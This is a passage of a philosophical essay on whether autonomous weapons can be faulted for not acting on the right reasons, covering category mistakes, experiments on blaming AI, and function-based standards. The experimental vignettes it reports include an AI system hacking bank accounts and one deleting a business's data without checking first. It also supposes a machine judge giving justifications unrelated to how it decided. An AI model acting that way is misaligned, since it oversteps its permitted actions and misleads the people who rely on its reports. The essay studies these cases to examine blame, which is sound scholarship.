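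His account fits the Harpy well because somebody decided to attack radar. It fits less well when a weapon has learned to recognise targets from examples and nobody can say exactly what it looks for. A commenter on Robillard's blog post raised this difficulty, imagining programmers who build a weapon that learns and set it to fire according to how a situation compares with what it has learned. So many people would be involved, each so loosely connected to a particular death, that it would be hard to know whom to judge. The commenter grants that there may be no responsibility gap in principle, but thinks there could be one in practice.

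Robillard and Riesen both believe that people remain responsible. Robillard worries that talk of "fully autonomous" weapons encourages designers and programmers to think that they are not responsible, while Riesen welcomes the way autonomous weapons spread the blame. Riesen compares a lone commander with a panel of eleven people who vote on a drone strike that will also kill three civilians. He prefers the panel even if it is no more likely to be right, because he thinks it is worse for one person to bear a great deal of guilt than for many people to bear a little each. The dead civilians' families could reasonably reply that, although this may be kinder to the people who make the decision, their own loss is no smaller and they now have nobody in particular to hold to account.

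### Whether Robillard's two options cover every case

Everything is either an agent or not, so in one sense Robillard has covered every possibility, but his assumptions about agency are doubtful. He assumes that whatever makes genuine decisions is also responsible for them and has rights or interests. If something can make genuine decisions without being responsible for them, or without having rights or interests, there may be room for the kind of weapon that he calls incoherent.

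Semler argues that an agent can do wrong without being responsible for it. She thinks a being can act wrongly if it acts intentionally and has moral concepts, but is responsible only if it can also respond to moral reasons and understand them. A child who punches a classmate does something wrong, although she may be too young for us to hold her responsible. Robillard allows that a weapon's responsibility could be a matter of degree, in proportion to its autonomy. This would explain why we hold a child partly responsible, but Semler is describing agents that do wrong and are not responsible at all. She also argues that a moral agent need not be conscious. If only conscious beings have rights, as many philosophers think, then a moral agent could have no rights.

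So Robillard is wrong to say that genuine decisions without responsibility are incoherent. But his mistake does not help Purves and colleagues very much. Semler thinks that intentional action requires mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions, and Purves and colleagues deny that machines have any. To treat the weapon like the child, they would have to give up their claim that the weapon cannot act for reasons.

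Skerker and colleagues, who include two of the original objectors, look for a position between agent and tool. They accept that a simple weapon is only something a person uses to kill. A sophisticated one, they say, might follow the rules of war at least as well as a soldier and still not be a moral agent. A soldier may break those rules by mistaking a camera for a gun, by reacting a moment too late, or by seeing the facts clearly but giving too little weight to civilian lives. A machine could outdo soldiers by seeing better and reacting faster, without understanding anything about the value of life. Skerker and colleagues conclude that an officer who sends such a machine outsources the killing to it, although it is not a moral agent.

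They are right that following moral rules does not require moral understanding. But it is less clear why seeing better and reacting faster should mean that a machine has taken over the killing. A guided missile hits its target more accurately than a soldier throwing a grenade, and we still say that the person who launched it did the killing. Skerker and colleagues stress that the autonomous weapon selects people to attack on its own. Robillard would answer that it selects them as a sieve selects pebbles, and how well it selects them does not show that he is wrong.

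They also reply to Robillard directly. If enemy soldiers had a moral relationship with the designers of a weapon, they say, those soldiers could permissibly attack a retired engineer for an aircraft he helped design thirty years ago. That conclusion is absurd, but Robillard doesn't have to accept it. He spreads the responsibility over everyone who designs, deploys and uses the weapon, and he can hold the engineer partly responsible for a death without thinking that anyone may shoot him for it.

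### Whether the reply proves too much

A soldier who cares too little about the people he kills has a moral fault, and a soldier who doesn't care about them at all seems worse. A machine cannot even grasp what a life is. Skerker and colleagues say it is in a worse position than the sociopath, who at least knows what his own life means to him. Yet according to the category-mistake reply, the machine has no moral fault of this kind. One might suspect a mistake in a reply that exempts a thing from a standard because it falls too far short of it.

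Defenders of the reply can answer that the machine is not on the same moral scale as the soldiers. A stone has never told the truth, but it is not less honest than a habitual liar. Nor does the machine have an excuse, as the host with the poisoned cake did. The host needed one because he was the sort of being that can do wrong by serving poison. It is also normal for new abilities to make new faults possible. A baby who wakes the house at three in the morning is not inconsiderate, but a fifteen-year-old who did the same could be.

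The sociopath is a harder case, because defenders of the reply must say what they mean by "can act for reasons". If they mean reasons of any kind, then the sociopath can act for reasons, since he kills because he enjoys following orders, and we may fault him for ignoring the moral ones. But then we would also have to fault a lion that kills a gazelle because it is hungry. Semler thinks that lions act but do nothing wrong when they kill, because they have no sense of morality.

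Alternatively, they might mean that the thing must be able to act for moral reasons. This leaves out the lion and the machine, but also the sociopath, if he really cannot see another person's pain as a reason to stop. A defender of this version would have to say that the sociopath's killings in a just war are not flawed for lack of moral reasons. Burri's point about the sociopath's superior officer would then have to explain all of our unease about the sociopath.

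Semler's account suggests a compromise in which the standard might apply to anyone who has moral concepts, even if he cannot properly appreciate the reasons behind them. A sociopath may know that people call cruelty wrong and understand what they mean, and we can fault him for not caring. A machine with no concepts would still be exempt. This seems to me the best way to defend the reply, but it depends on what sociopaths understand, and the evidence about that is mixed.

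The reply also counts against some arguments for autonomous weapons. Skerker and colleagues concede that a weapon that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. They add that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about bad reasons would favour the machines. But lacking hatred does not make a machine kind or fair-minded, just as lacking sympathy does not make it cruel. Someone who wants to replace hateful soldiers with machines can say that this will reduce hatred on the battlefield, but should not give the machines moral credit for it.

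After making that concession, Skerker and colleagues change the objection so that it requires soldiers only to be capable of acting for moral reasons, not to actually act for the right ones. In their view, soldiers on both sides of a war give up their right not to be attacked, but only to enemies who can understand what killing means and can have duties. A weapon cannot have duties, so it cannot receive permission to attack them, and the officer who sends it violates the rights of the people it kills. Skerker and colleagues say the same about an army of trained dogs.

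The category-mistake reply does not refute this argument, because the argument does not depend on the weapon's being at fault. Similarly, a dog is not at fault for being unable to witness a will, but a will witnessed only by a dog is still invalid. It is disputed whether soldiers give up their rights on these terms. Many philosophers deny that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause have any permission to kill, and Skerker and colleagues say that they are mainly trying to explain why people find these weapons repellent, not to convince sceptics. One of the three does not share the feeling that being killed by a robot is worse than being killed by a terrorist. If their account is correct, a soldier wounded by the weapon has good reason to resent the officer who sent it, but no reason to resent the weapon itself.

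## What a category mistake is, and whether this is one

Purves and colleagues could be wrong about autonomous weapons without making a category mistake. Someone who says that 2 + 2 = 5 has made an ordinary error, but someone who says that the number two is blue seems to have made a stranger one, a category mistake. Defenders of the category-mistake reply think that the right-reasons objection makes this second kind of error. Philosophers and linguists disagree about what makes such errors strange, and on some of their theories a defender of the reply cannot state its conclusion.

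### Ryle's visitor

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake". His best-known example, from *The Concept of Mind* (1949), is a foreigner who visits Oxford for the first time. His hosts show him colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and then he asks where the university is. He thinks they have left out a building. They explain that the university consists of all the things he has seen, working together in a certain way, and isn't one more thing of the same sort as the colleges.

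Ryle thought that people who believe in a mind separate from the body are like this visitor. They see everything a person says and does, and then look for the mind as something extra. He called their view "one big mistake and a mistake of a special kind". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, he was influenced by Bertrand Russell's work on paradoxes about sets that are, or are not, members of themselves. Russell argued that it is meaningless to say that a set is a member of itself, so nobody can properly state the paradoxes. Ryle hoped to get rid of many other philosophical puzzles in the same way.

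If it is meaningless to call a machine morally deficient, there is nothing left to argue about, including racist soldiers and right intention. But the question Ryle's visitor asks isn't meaningless. A taxi passenger on the edge of town could ask it in the same words and get directions. We can tell that the visitor is confused about what a university is only because he asks after seeing all the colleges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is not entirely clear how the mistake Ryle found in theories of the mind relates to the simple examples he had discussed earlier, such as "Saturday is in bed".

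Ryle's visitor may even be more useful to people who think that machines do have reasons. Suppose an engineer shows a critic a weapon's cameras, its software and a long record of its decisions, and the critic asks where its reasons are. Ryle thought that naming a person's motive, as when we say that a man boasts from vanity, mainly describes how the person tends to behave and does not report a hidden event behind the behaviour. A follower of Ryle could therefore accuse the critic of the visitor's mistake, which is to look for the reasons as a further item alongside everything the engineer has shown. That objection would threaten the reply's premise that machines have no reasons.

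### Why "the number two is green" sounds wrong

Philosophers have no agreed definition of a category mistake. One dictionary defines it, roughly, as attributing to a thing a quality that properly belongs only to things of another category. If "properly" means "truly", this definition also covers ordinary false statements such as "two is odd", which attributes to the number two a quality that only odd numbers have. So philosophers mostly count a sentence as a category mistake if it sounds wrong in the way that "the number two is green" does. They have proposed several explanations of why such sentences sound wrong.

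Noam Chomsky suggested in 1965 that category mistakes break the rules of grammar. On his account, words carry features such as "animate", and "sincerity admires the boy" is ungrammatical because "admire" needs an animate subject. The account becomes awkward with finer distinctions. Hebrew has a special verb for putting on socks, and using it for gloves is a category mistake, so Hebrew grammar would need a feature just for socks. The account also makes it hard to explain why "John said that the number two is green" is good English but "John said that rides boy the on" is not.

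The most popular view has been that sentences expressing category mistakes are grammatical but meaningless. However, "the thing I am thinking about is green" makes sense when the speaker is thinking about a pen, and it doesn't lose its meaning when she thinks about the number two instead. A more cautious view is that the words keep their meaning but the speaker fails to say anything with them on that occasion. But if somebody says, "This pen is green. So is the number two," the remark about the pen has already settled which colour she means, so it is hard to see what is missing.

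Others think that the speaker does say something, but that it is neither true nor false. Timothy Williamson argues that this leads to a contradiction. It seems obvious that the claim that two is green is true if two is green, and false if two is not green. So if the claim is neither true nor false, then two is not green, and it is also not the case that two is not green. We could avoid the contradiction by giving up the principle that seemed obvious, and the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") provides some independent reason to do so, but the principle is too plausible to give up just to explain category mistakes.

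A simpler view is that category mistakes are false. W. V. Quine dismissed the idea that they are meaningless as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences", and Arthur Prior complained that people who called them false had become heretics. They might sound odd because it is strange to tell someone an obvious falsehood. But "2 + 2 = 5" is also obviously false and doesn't sound odd in the same way.

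Ofra Magidor, in *Category Mistakes* (2013), explains the oddness by what a speaker takes for granted. Someone who says "George stopped smoking" or "George didn't stop smoking" takes for granted that George used to smoke. If everyone knows that he never smoked, both remarks are out of place. Philosophers call this kind of assumption a presupposition. On Magidor's account, "the number two is green" presupposes that the number two has a colour. That explains why "the number two isn't green" sounds just as odd, and why "if numbers have colours, then the number two is green" sounds much better. It is less clear how this account distinguishes category mistakes from other sentences with false presuppositions, such as "the king of France is bald", which nobody calls a category mistake.

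### Three sentences about a machine

Purves and colleagues argue that because the machine does not act for the right reasons, it, or its decision, is morally deficient. Defenders of the reply say that the machine is not morally deficient. The theories of category mistakes treat these sentences differently.

"The machine does not act for the right reasons" can sound a little odd because it may suggest that the machine acts for other reasons, perhaps bad ones, as the corrupt minister does with her tax on sugary drinks. "The number two isn't green" similarly suggests that two is some other colour. But the speaker can remove the suggestion by explaining herself. "The number two has no colour, so it isn't green" is pedantic but true. Purves and colleagues argue in the same way that a machine has no reasons at all, so it doesn't act for the right ones. If they are correct about machines, that statement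 is true too.

If the objection contains a category mistake, it comes in the step from what the machine lacks to the claim that the machine is deficient, not in the claim about what it lacks. The number two has no colour, but it would be very strange to conclude that it looks drab, because only something that could have looked brighter can look drab. In the same way, a machine is deficient in lacking reasons only if it ought to have had them.

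"The machine is morally deficient" is grammatical, and "Purves thinks that the machine is morally deficient" is an ordinary report of an opinion. The first sentence also seems meaningful. Suppose investigators don't yet know whether a soldier or an autonomous weapon shot a prisoner, and one of them says, "Whatever fired that shot was morally deficient." The others understand her, and her words won't become meaningless if they later discover that it was the weapon.

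Defenders of the reply have a further reason not to call the sentence meaningless. If "the machine is morally deficient" is meaningless, then so is "the machine is not morally deficient," which is the conclusion they want to reach. They have a similar problem if the sentence is neither true nor false. They could then say that it isn't true that the machine is morally deficient, but not that the machine is not morally deficient, though most people would take these to be the same thing.

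On Quine's and Prior's view, it is false that the machine is morally deficient, so it is true that it isn't. People might still avoid saying so because it sounds like praise for the machine's character. "My kettle isn't jealous" is also true, but sounds odd for much the same reason.

The reply needs to show only that the machine is not at fault for lacking the right reasons, and its premises already imply this. Calling the objection a category mistake adds a claim about how the sentence sounds or what it means, which a defender of the reply would have to support separately. That claim is hard to support because philosophers have argued for years about whether machines are morally deficient, as they have not about clear category mistakes such as "The number two is green."

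Magidor's account makes the label less important in another way. She argues that the presuppositions behind category mistakes are quite specific. For instance, "is green" presupposes only that the thing has a colour, not that it is a physical object. A philosopher can therefore say, "Not only physical objects but also afterimages have colours. This afterimage, for example, is green", without sounding odd. Similarly, someone could say, "Not only people but also machines that choose whom to kill are subject to moral standards, and this machine falls short of them." A listener may reject the claim about moral standards, but if he accepts it for the sake of argument, the criticism of this machine sounds fine. The disagreement is therefore about whether moral standards apply to such machines at all, and no one can settle that by pointing out that a sentence sounds strange.

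How strange a sentence sounds also depends on who hears it. "The priest is pregnant" sounds bizarre to people who assume that all priests are men, but not to members of a church that ordains women. "The machine is morally deficient" may likewise sound absurd at a conference on the philosophy of action but unremarkable to someone whose files a computer program has just deleted.

### What ordinary speakers say

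Philosophers recognise category mistakes by how odd a sentence sounds, so it matters how sentences that blame a machine sound to people with no theory to defend. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) report that they were surprised to find a good deal of research in which ordinary people did not baulk at blaming robots. Many philosophers have assumed instead that blaming a robot sounds absurd to everyone. The paper quotes Sparrow's remark that "we typically baulk at the idea", and adds that, to many, feeling indignation towards a robot or trying to make it feel sorry sounds like a category mistake.

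In an early experiment from 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues asked 316 people, across two online studies, to judge a human or a robot facing a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards a single person. Participants thought it less wrong for the robot than for the human to divert the trolley, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not saving the larger number. Stuart and Kneer report that in other experiments by Malle's group, roughly 60 to 70 per cent of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents. A large minority were not, but far fewer people would be comfortable with a clear category mistake, such as saying that the number two has a colour.

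Stuart and Kneer wanted to know whether people blame robots because they think robots have guilty minds. They told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "which can make its own decisions". The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether anyone fell ill. Participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved, both from 1 to 7.

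Participants judged the action about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. They blamed the robot somewhat less than the others, but for all three, whether Jarvis had known about the pollution mattered most. Participants then rated four statements: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it in quotation marks, that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. If people speak of a robot's knowledge only figuratively, they should prefer "knew" in quotation marks or "had information" when Jarvis is a robot. Stuart and Kneer found no sign of this preference and concluded that people mean it literally when they say a robot knows something.

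That conclusion is too strong. In the versions where Jarvis knew about the pollution, the story included the sentence "Jarvis knows this," so participants who agreed that the robot knew were repeating what they had been told. They also rated each statement separately, so they could agree with all four without choosing between them. And the story described a robot that has knowledge and makes its own decisions, which are the assumptions that, on Magidor's account, would stop blame from sounding odd. The right-reasons objection, however, is about a machine that has no beliefs at all.

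Another of their results suggests that people do speak loosely. Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, but they didn't treat the human or the company this way. Stuart and Kneer suspect that when somebody has suffered, people look for a human to hold responsible and so become less willing to blame a robot. If so, people may blame machines freely when little is at stake and take it back when the matter is serious. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't.

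More recent experiments compare how much people blame a machine and the person using it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who asks an AI system to make money, which the system does by hacking into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average of 78.4 for blame and the user 45. In a second study, with about 160 people, some read that the user had told the AI to hack the accounts. They gave the AI an average of 47.4 and the user 86.7.

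So people blame a machine less when it only follows orders, as one would expect if they regard it as more of a tool. But 47.4 is still far from zero. Participants in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* also gave the machine more responsibility when it played a larger part. About 300 people read about a legal decision in which an AI system had low, moderate or high involvement. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average responsibility they gave the AI rose from 1.99 with low involvement to 4.76 with high involvement, while the responsibility they gave the humans fell from 5.56 to 3.87.

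But people can use "responsible" and "blame" without making a moral criticism. We say that a traffic jam was responsible for our being late, and we may even blame the jam, without thinking that it behaved badly. Some participants may have meant only that the AI made a large difference to what happened. Carro and Lagnado asked separately about causes and blame, and when the AI was following orders, it scored 62.2 as a cause and 47.4 for blame. This suggests that participants distinguished the two, but they may not have meant by "blame" what a philosopher means by it.

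Mock jurors' judgements show more clearly what people may mean. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to judge accidents involving generative AI, such as the loss of a business's data. They first explained that legal fault involves a lack of care, a causal contribution and foreseeable harm. Participants then said whether the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI system were each at fault, and divided 100 per cent of the fault among them.

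Of the 190 participants in the main analysis, 69, or 36 per cent, gave the AI system some fault in at least one of the two accidents they judged. One gave it 65 per cent because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first", which is how one might criticise a careless employee. Another gave it less because it was up to the company to teach it not to repeat confidential information. Most participants gave it none, but they could choose only between some fault and zero fault, so we can't tell whether they thought the AI was innocent or that it made no sense to ask whether it was at fault. Stuart and Kneer's scale has the same limitation, because its lowest point was "no blame at all".

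People who blame an AI might really mean the company behind it, just as a waiter who says that the ham sandwich left without paying means the customer. The waiter's remark would be a category mistake only if he meant it literally. Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. They told participants that the AI was not a legal person and could bear no fault, then asked them to divide the fault again. If "the AI" had just been another name for the company, the company should have taken over the AI's whole share. But in 71 of the 97 cases in which participants had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or even the victim. Many participants may have just scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, but even they were not treating the AI's fault as the company's.

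Participants who faulted the AI may have been thinking of something like a defect, as when someone says a car's brakes were at fault without attributing any thoughts to them. The amount of fault they assigned had little or no connection with how much they thought the AI systems they use can plan, control themselves or feel pleasure and pain. But Stuart and Kneer cite several experiments in which people blamed a machine more when they thought it had more of a mind. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes the evidence on blaming machines as mixed and strongly dependent on context.

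The way experimenters ask can also encourage blame. *The Double Standard of Ownership* warns that harm makes people look for someone to blame, and that when they have only one candidate, they may blame that one. Stuart and Kneer asked only about Jarvis, so participants who were angry about the poisoned water had nobody else to rate. The experiments also differ greatly from the case in the right-reasons objection, because their machines pollute water, rob banks or delete files, while the machine in the objection always does the right thing. Someone who blames a robot for poisoning a village might find it bizarre to criticise a robot for not caring about the villagers when it had made their water safer.

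Even so, the experiments count against the idea that blaming a machine is as plainly absurd as giving a number a colour, though they can't show that anyone is right to do it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the work of the philosopher Adriana Placani, who calls it a dangerous fallacy to treat AI systems as moral actors, because they can't be moved by trust or goodwill. She could be right even if most people disagreed with her. But if people blame machines because they wrongly believe that machines have knowledge and intentions, their mistake is about machines, not about what "blame" means. A driver who accuses his satnav of lying because he thinks it wanted him to be late understands what lying is, but is wrong about the satnav.

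## The bicycle comparison: when a lack is a defect

A machine that lacks something is deficient only if it ought to have it. Defenders of the category-mistake reply sometimes illustrate this point with a bicycle. Four steady wheels would keep a bicycle from falling over when it stops, but it is not a worse bicycle for having only two. In the same way, they say, a machine that cannot act for reasons is not a morally worse machine.

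A mere lack is the absence of a feature that a thing was never supposed to have, such as extra wheels on a bicycle. A missing brake would be a deficiency, because an ordinary bicycle ought to have brakes. According to the comparison, a machine that does not act on the right reasons has a mere lack, not a deficiency.

The comparison is inexact because it moves from a worse bicycle to a *morally* worse machine, and the number of wheels on a bicycle is not a moral matter. A parallel conclusion would be only that a weapon without reasons is not a worse weapon. Purves and colleagues can agree with that, since they allow that such a weapon might do better than soldiers. They object to letting it decide who dies. Whether the comparison answers that objection depends on when lacking something counts against a thing, and on which standards apply to it.

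### Blindness and the mole

Aristotle observes in the *Categories* that we call a creature toothless or blind only if it lacks teeth or sight at a time when by nature it should have them. We don't call an animal toothless if its species never has teeth, or if it is still too young for them. Philosophers call the lack of something that a thing should have a privation.

Aristotle points out that "Socrates has sight" and "Socrates is blind" can both be false, because neither fits him before the age at which sight is natural. But it is always true that Socrates either has sight or does not have it. "The machine does not act for the right reasons" is a plain denial, like "Socrates does not have sight", so it can be true of a machine or a stone. "The machine is heartless" is more like "Socrates is blind", since it suggests that something is missing. Critics do describe autonomous weapons this way,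 and Arandjelović lists "heartlessness" as one of the four main groups of objections to them.

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle allows looser ways of speaking. We may say that a plant is "deprived" of eyes, although no plant would naturally have them. We may also say that a mole and a blind man are both deprived of sight, but in different senses: the mole lacks what its genus (animals in general) naturally has, while the blind man lacks what he himself would normally have.

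A defender of the right-reasons objection could use the mole example to argue that a weapon without reasons, which lacks nothing compared with other machines, lacks something that the other members of a wider group have. That group is everything that selects people to kill in war, and for most of history it contained only human beings. But a mole that cannot see may be perfectly healthy. Comparing it with animals in general shows that it is unusual, and we would need another argument to show that anything is wrong with it.

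Thomas Aquinas relies on the same distinction in Question 48 of the first part of his *Summa Theologiae*. He thinks an absence of good is evil only when it is a privation, meaning that a thing lacks a good it should have. Lacking the speed of a roe deer or the strength of a lion does not make a man bad. If it did, Aquinas argues, everything would be bad, since everything lacks some good that belongs to something else.

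This argument refutes the inference that a machine is flawed simply because acting for moral reasons is valuable and the machine can't do it. By the same reasoning, a soldier would be flawed because he can't see in infrared. Purves and colleagues avoid this mistake because they claim that whatever decides to kill *ought* to have the right reasons. Aristotle and Aquinas base this kind of "ought" on a thing's nature, and it is not obvious that a weapon's nature requires it to have reasons.

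### Good and bad of a kind

Geach (1956), in *Good and Evil*, argues that "good" and "bad" always depend on the noun that goes with them. Suppose one person can see that a distant object is red, and her colour-blind friend, who has sharper eyes, can see that it is a car. Between them they know that it is a red car. They could not learn that it is a good car by having one of them find out that it is good and the other that it is a car. *What Is an Attributive Adjective?* notes Frank Sibley's complaint that Geach never properly defines the distinction between words like "good" and words like "red", but the example makes it fairly clear. Turp (2016), in *Goodness*, concludes that we can't evaluate something in this way until we grasp what kind of thing it is, and he thinks that artefacts are the clearest cases.

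If Geach is right, when someone calls a machine deficient, we should ask, "A deficient what?" Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Normativity* (2008) helps to explain why "machine" is a poor answer. She argues that only some kinds set a standard for their members. What a toaster is determines what a good toaster has to do, but there are no good or bad pebbles as such. Some kinds also determine when a member is defective, and Thomson uses these to explain what things ought to do. On her account, a toaster ought to toast bread because it is a defective toaster if it doesn't.

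"Machine" seems closer to "pebble" than to "toaster". Sewing machines, landmines and chess computers are all machines, but there is no one thing they all have to do well. So the argument compares bicycles, which have a fairly clear standard, with a group too broad to have one. The comparison works better if we replace "machine" with "autonomous weapon" or "program that allocates hospital beds".

Philippa Foot extends the idea to living things in *Natural Goodness* (2001). A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt has a natural defect, because wolves live by hunting together. Lacking a feature typical of the species isn't always a defect. If the blue patch on a blue tit's head plays no part in how blue tits live, there is nothing wrong with a blue tit that lacks one. Foot thinks that moral faults are natural defects in human beings. People need to rely on one another's promises,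 much as wolves need to hunt together, so someone who breaks his word whenever it suits him is defective as a human being.

This view of morality would support the category-mistake reply, though many philosophers reject it. If moral standards are standards for being a good human being, a machine can't fall short of them, just as a bicycle isn't defective for not hunting with the pack. Kant thought that morality binds all rational beings, whatever their species. His followers would draw the boundary in a different place from Foot, but a machine without reasons would still be outside it.

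Geach's view has a well-known difficulty. Someone can think that a nuclear missile is evil without thinking that it is a bad missile. Some critics conclude that we can call things bad without having a kind in mind. If they are right, an autonomous weapon could be a flawless weapon and still be morally bad. But people who call the missile evil object to the cities it could destroy, not to anything it lacks. So the example allows for moral objections to autonomous weapons, but it doesn't support an objection that depends on the weapon lacking something.

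### Function and malfunction

A wolf's way of life shows what wolves need, but it is less clear what determines how a bicycle ought to be. Ruth Millikan offers an answer in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), which explains a thing's function by its history. Factories keep making brake blocks of a certain design because earlier blocks of that design slowed bicycles down, so slowing bicycles down is the function of each new block. A block that has hardened with age and no longer grips still has this function, and it malfunctions because it can't perform it. A new invention has no earlier copies, so it gets its function from what its maker designed it to do.

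A bicycle that falls over when its rider lets go is not malfunctioning, because nobody ever copied a bicycle for the ability to stay upright by itself. Likewise, no engineer copies a targeting program because earlier versions cared about the people in the tanks. A weapon designed to spare ambulances malfunctions if it fires at one, but it is working as it should if it correctly identifies an enemy tank and destroys it without concern for the crew.

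People also use things for jobs unrelated to their function. Someone may hold a door open with a paperback. If the door pushes it aside, the paperback is a bad doorstop, but there is nothing wrong with it as a book.

### The rider who cannot balance

A kind standard depends on what sort of thing something is. A role standard depends on the job people give it, whatever sort of thing it is. The two standards give different results for the bicycle.

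Suppose a mechanic inspects a bicycle and finds that the brakes grip, the wheels are straight and the chain runs smoothly. By the standard for its kind, the bicycle has no fault. A physiotherapist then lends it to a patient who has lost his sense of balance after a stroke and wants to ride to the shops, and he falls off. The bicycle has not changed, but for this job having only two wheels is a real shortcoming, and a cycle with four would have been better.

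The remedies also differ. The mechanic could have repaired failed brakes, but a sound bicycle that a patient can't ride has nothing to repair, so the patient needs another vehicle. Foot makes a similar distinction between a horse's natural goodness and the goodness it has because it carries us as we want. A horse that throws every rider may be healthy and fast, but it is useless for riding.

So a bicycle is no worse by the kind standard for lacking four steady wheels, but it is worse by the role standard when the rider can't balance. Anyone who uses the comparison to dismiss the right-reasons objection assumes that only the kind standard matters. This is a large assumption, because Purves and colleagues worry about machines that take over a job people have done until now.

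### Weapons, soldiers and judges

An autonomous weapon, like any weapon, has to be reliable. Riesen borrows the idea of a tolerance level from engineering ethics, where it specifies how reliable a technology ought to be. An international body might, for example, limit the share of civilians among the people killed in a certain type of attack. A weapon that regularly exceeds the limit in conditions it was built for is defective. Riesen says that moral as well as practical reasons bear on where to set the level. If the limit allowed too many civilian deaths, he would blame the body that set it. The standard doesn't require the weapon to act for any particular reasons.

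When the weapon replaces a soldier, whether its inability to act for reasons is a defect depends on what the soldier's job includes. MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, writes that "it matters less what makes the call, more that it be the right call". He would choose a robot that kills only people who deserve it over a human who would kill someone who doesn't. One of his examples is a system that defends an aircraft carrier by shooting down whatever appears on its radar, starting with anything large, fast and close that does not identify itself as civilian. The ability to act for reasons would not help with a job that narrow.

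MacIntosh also points out that armies already define some people's part in an attack so strictly that they have no real decision to make, yet they may feel guilty for years. He would spare them that guilt by giving the job to a machine. Having no conscience is an advantage in such a job, just as a bicycle's having only two wheels is an advantage in a narrow lane.

Burri likewise denies that these weapons must be able to replace soldiers in every situation. In a passage Arandjelović quotes, she says it is enough that a conscientious officer sends them only where they can recognise conditions that make an attack permissible. This limits the job to what the machine can do. The physiotherapist could similarly mount the bicycle on a stand in the hospital gym, where it would not matter that the patient can't balance.

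Reducing the job may leave out something soldiers did without being asked. MacIntosh considers an idea he finds in Martha Nussbaum. Someone who has decided that justice requires a killing may find she can't go through with it, and come to think justice requires mercy. A machine that only carries out her plan would take away this opportunity. MacIntosh replies that we often have no reason to expect such a discovery at the last moment. He adds that we can also learn afterwards, for example by interviewing witnesses, or build machines that learn from experience and call off their own attacks. Whether or not this reply succeeds, the worry is about killing someone who should have lived, which the machine in the right-reasons objection never does.

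*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, defends a more general concern about roles. Heller thinks that critics misuse the word "decision" when they apply it to autonomous weapons. The paper argues that even if the machines don't decide as people do, they change the role of the people who used to decide, and that this change deserves scrutiny. It adds that the laws of war presuppose human abilities and limitations. If so, the description of a soldier's job may leave out acting for reasons only because everyone assumed a human would do the job.

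We also need to know whether the standard comes from ordinary soldiers or ideal ones, since Young thinks only ideal soldiers' reasons would make them preferable to a machine. A role standard can demand more than most people do, just as a speed limit still applies on a road where most drivers break it, but it doesn't normally demand perfection. Armies punish soldiers who shoot civilians, but they rarely ask about a soldier's reasons for firing at a lawful target. This suggests that acting for the right reasons is part of an ideal of soldiering and not of the minimum the job requires. If so, a machine could do the job adequately, though not admirably.

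The role of a judge seems more demanding. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, defends letting machines formulate, administer and enforce the law. He thinks we can design them without human biases. But a good judge needs more than a lack of bias. A judge who reaches the correct verdict by tossing a coin is unbiased and may have no improper motive. The losing side would still have a legitimate complaint, even though it deserved to lose, because a judge is supposed to decide a case on the evidence and the law.

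This example supports the right-reasons objection better than the sociopathic soldier does, because the fault is that the verdict lacked proper reasons, whether or not the judge acted on bad ones. But unlike a coin, a good legal program might have reached a different verdict if a witness had told a different story. If the program has no beliefs, it can't appreciate the evidence *as* a reason for the verdict, but it is not clear that the losing side needs it to. One purpose of requiring judges to explain their decisions is to let people check them and appeal. A program could serve this purpose if it accurately reported which considerations determined its verdict. If it gave a plausible justification unrelated to how it reached the verdict, it would fall short as a judge even if it always decided correctly.

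### Whether a role shortcoming is a moral one

If the patient breaks his hip falling off the bicycle, someone may be morally to blame, but we don't think the bicycle has a moral failing. It was unsuitable for him. Defenders of the category-mistake reply can say the same about a machine that makes a poor judge.

Calling a thing unsuitable can be too mild when the job has moral requirements. A surgeon ought to use a sterile scalpel for the patient's sake. If she uses a dirty one, the operation is morally objectionable even if the patient doesn't get an infection. The scalpel hasn't done anything wrong, but it lacks something the operation morally requires. The same would be true of a machine judge that can't appreciate reasons, if people on trial have a moral claim to a judge who can.

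*What's so bad about killer robots?* (2016) makes such a claim about war, arguing that killer robots are morally bad because they replace human agency with artificial agency. Semler, in a talk for the MINT research seminar, similarly argued that delegating certain decisions to AI turns what should be moral actions into mere behaviour. These claims don't require the machine to be at fault. Brey (2014) also offers a way to assess artefacts ethically without treating them as moral agents.

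Purves and colleagues could therefore restate their objection in terms of a role, by saying that killing in war is a job with a moral requirement to act for the right reasons, which a machine can't meet. The bicycle comparison doesn't refute this. It shows that a lack is a flaw only if some standard requires the missing feature, but it assumes, without showing, that no role requires acting for reasons. We know that the patient needs more than two wheels because we know why he wants a cycle. It is much harder to say whether an enemy soldier has a claim to be killed only by something that can act for reasons, and the comparison doesn't settle that question.

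### Who chooses the kind

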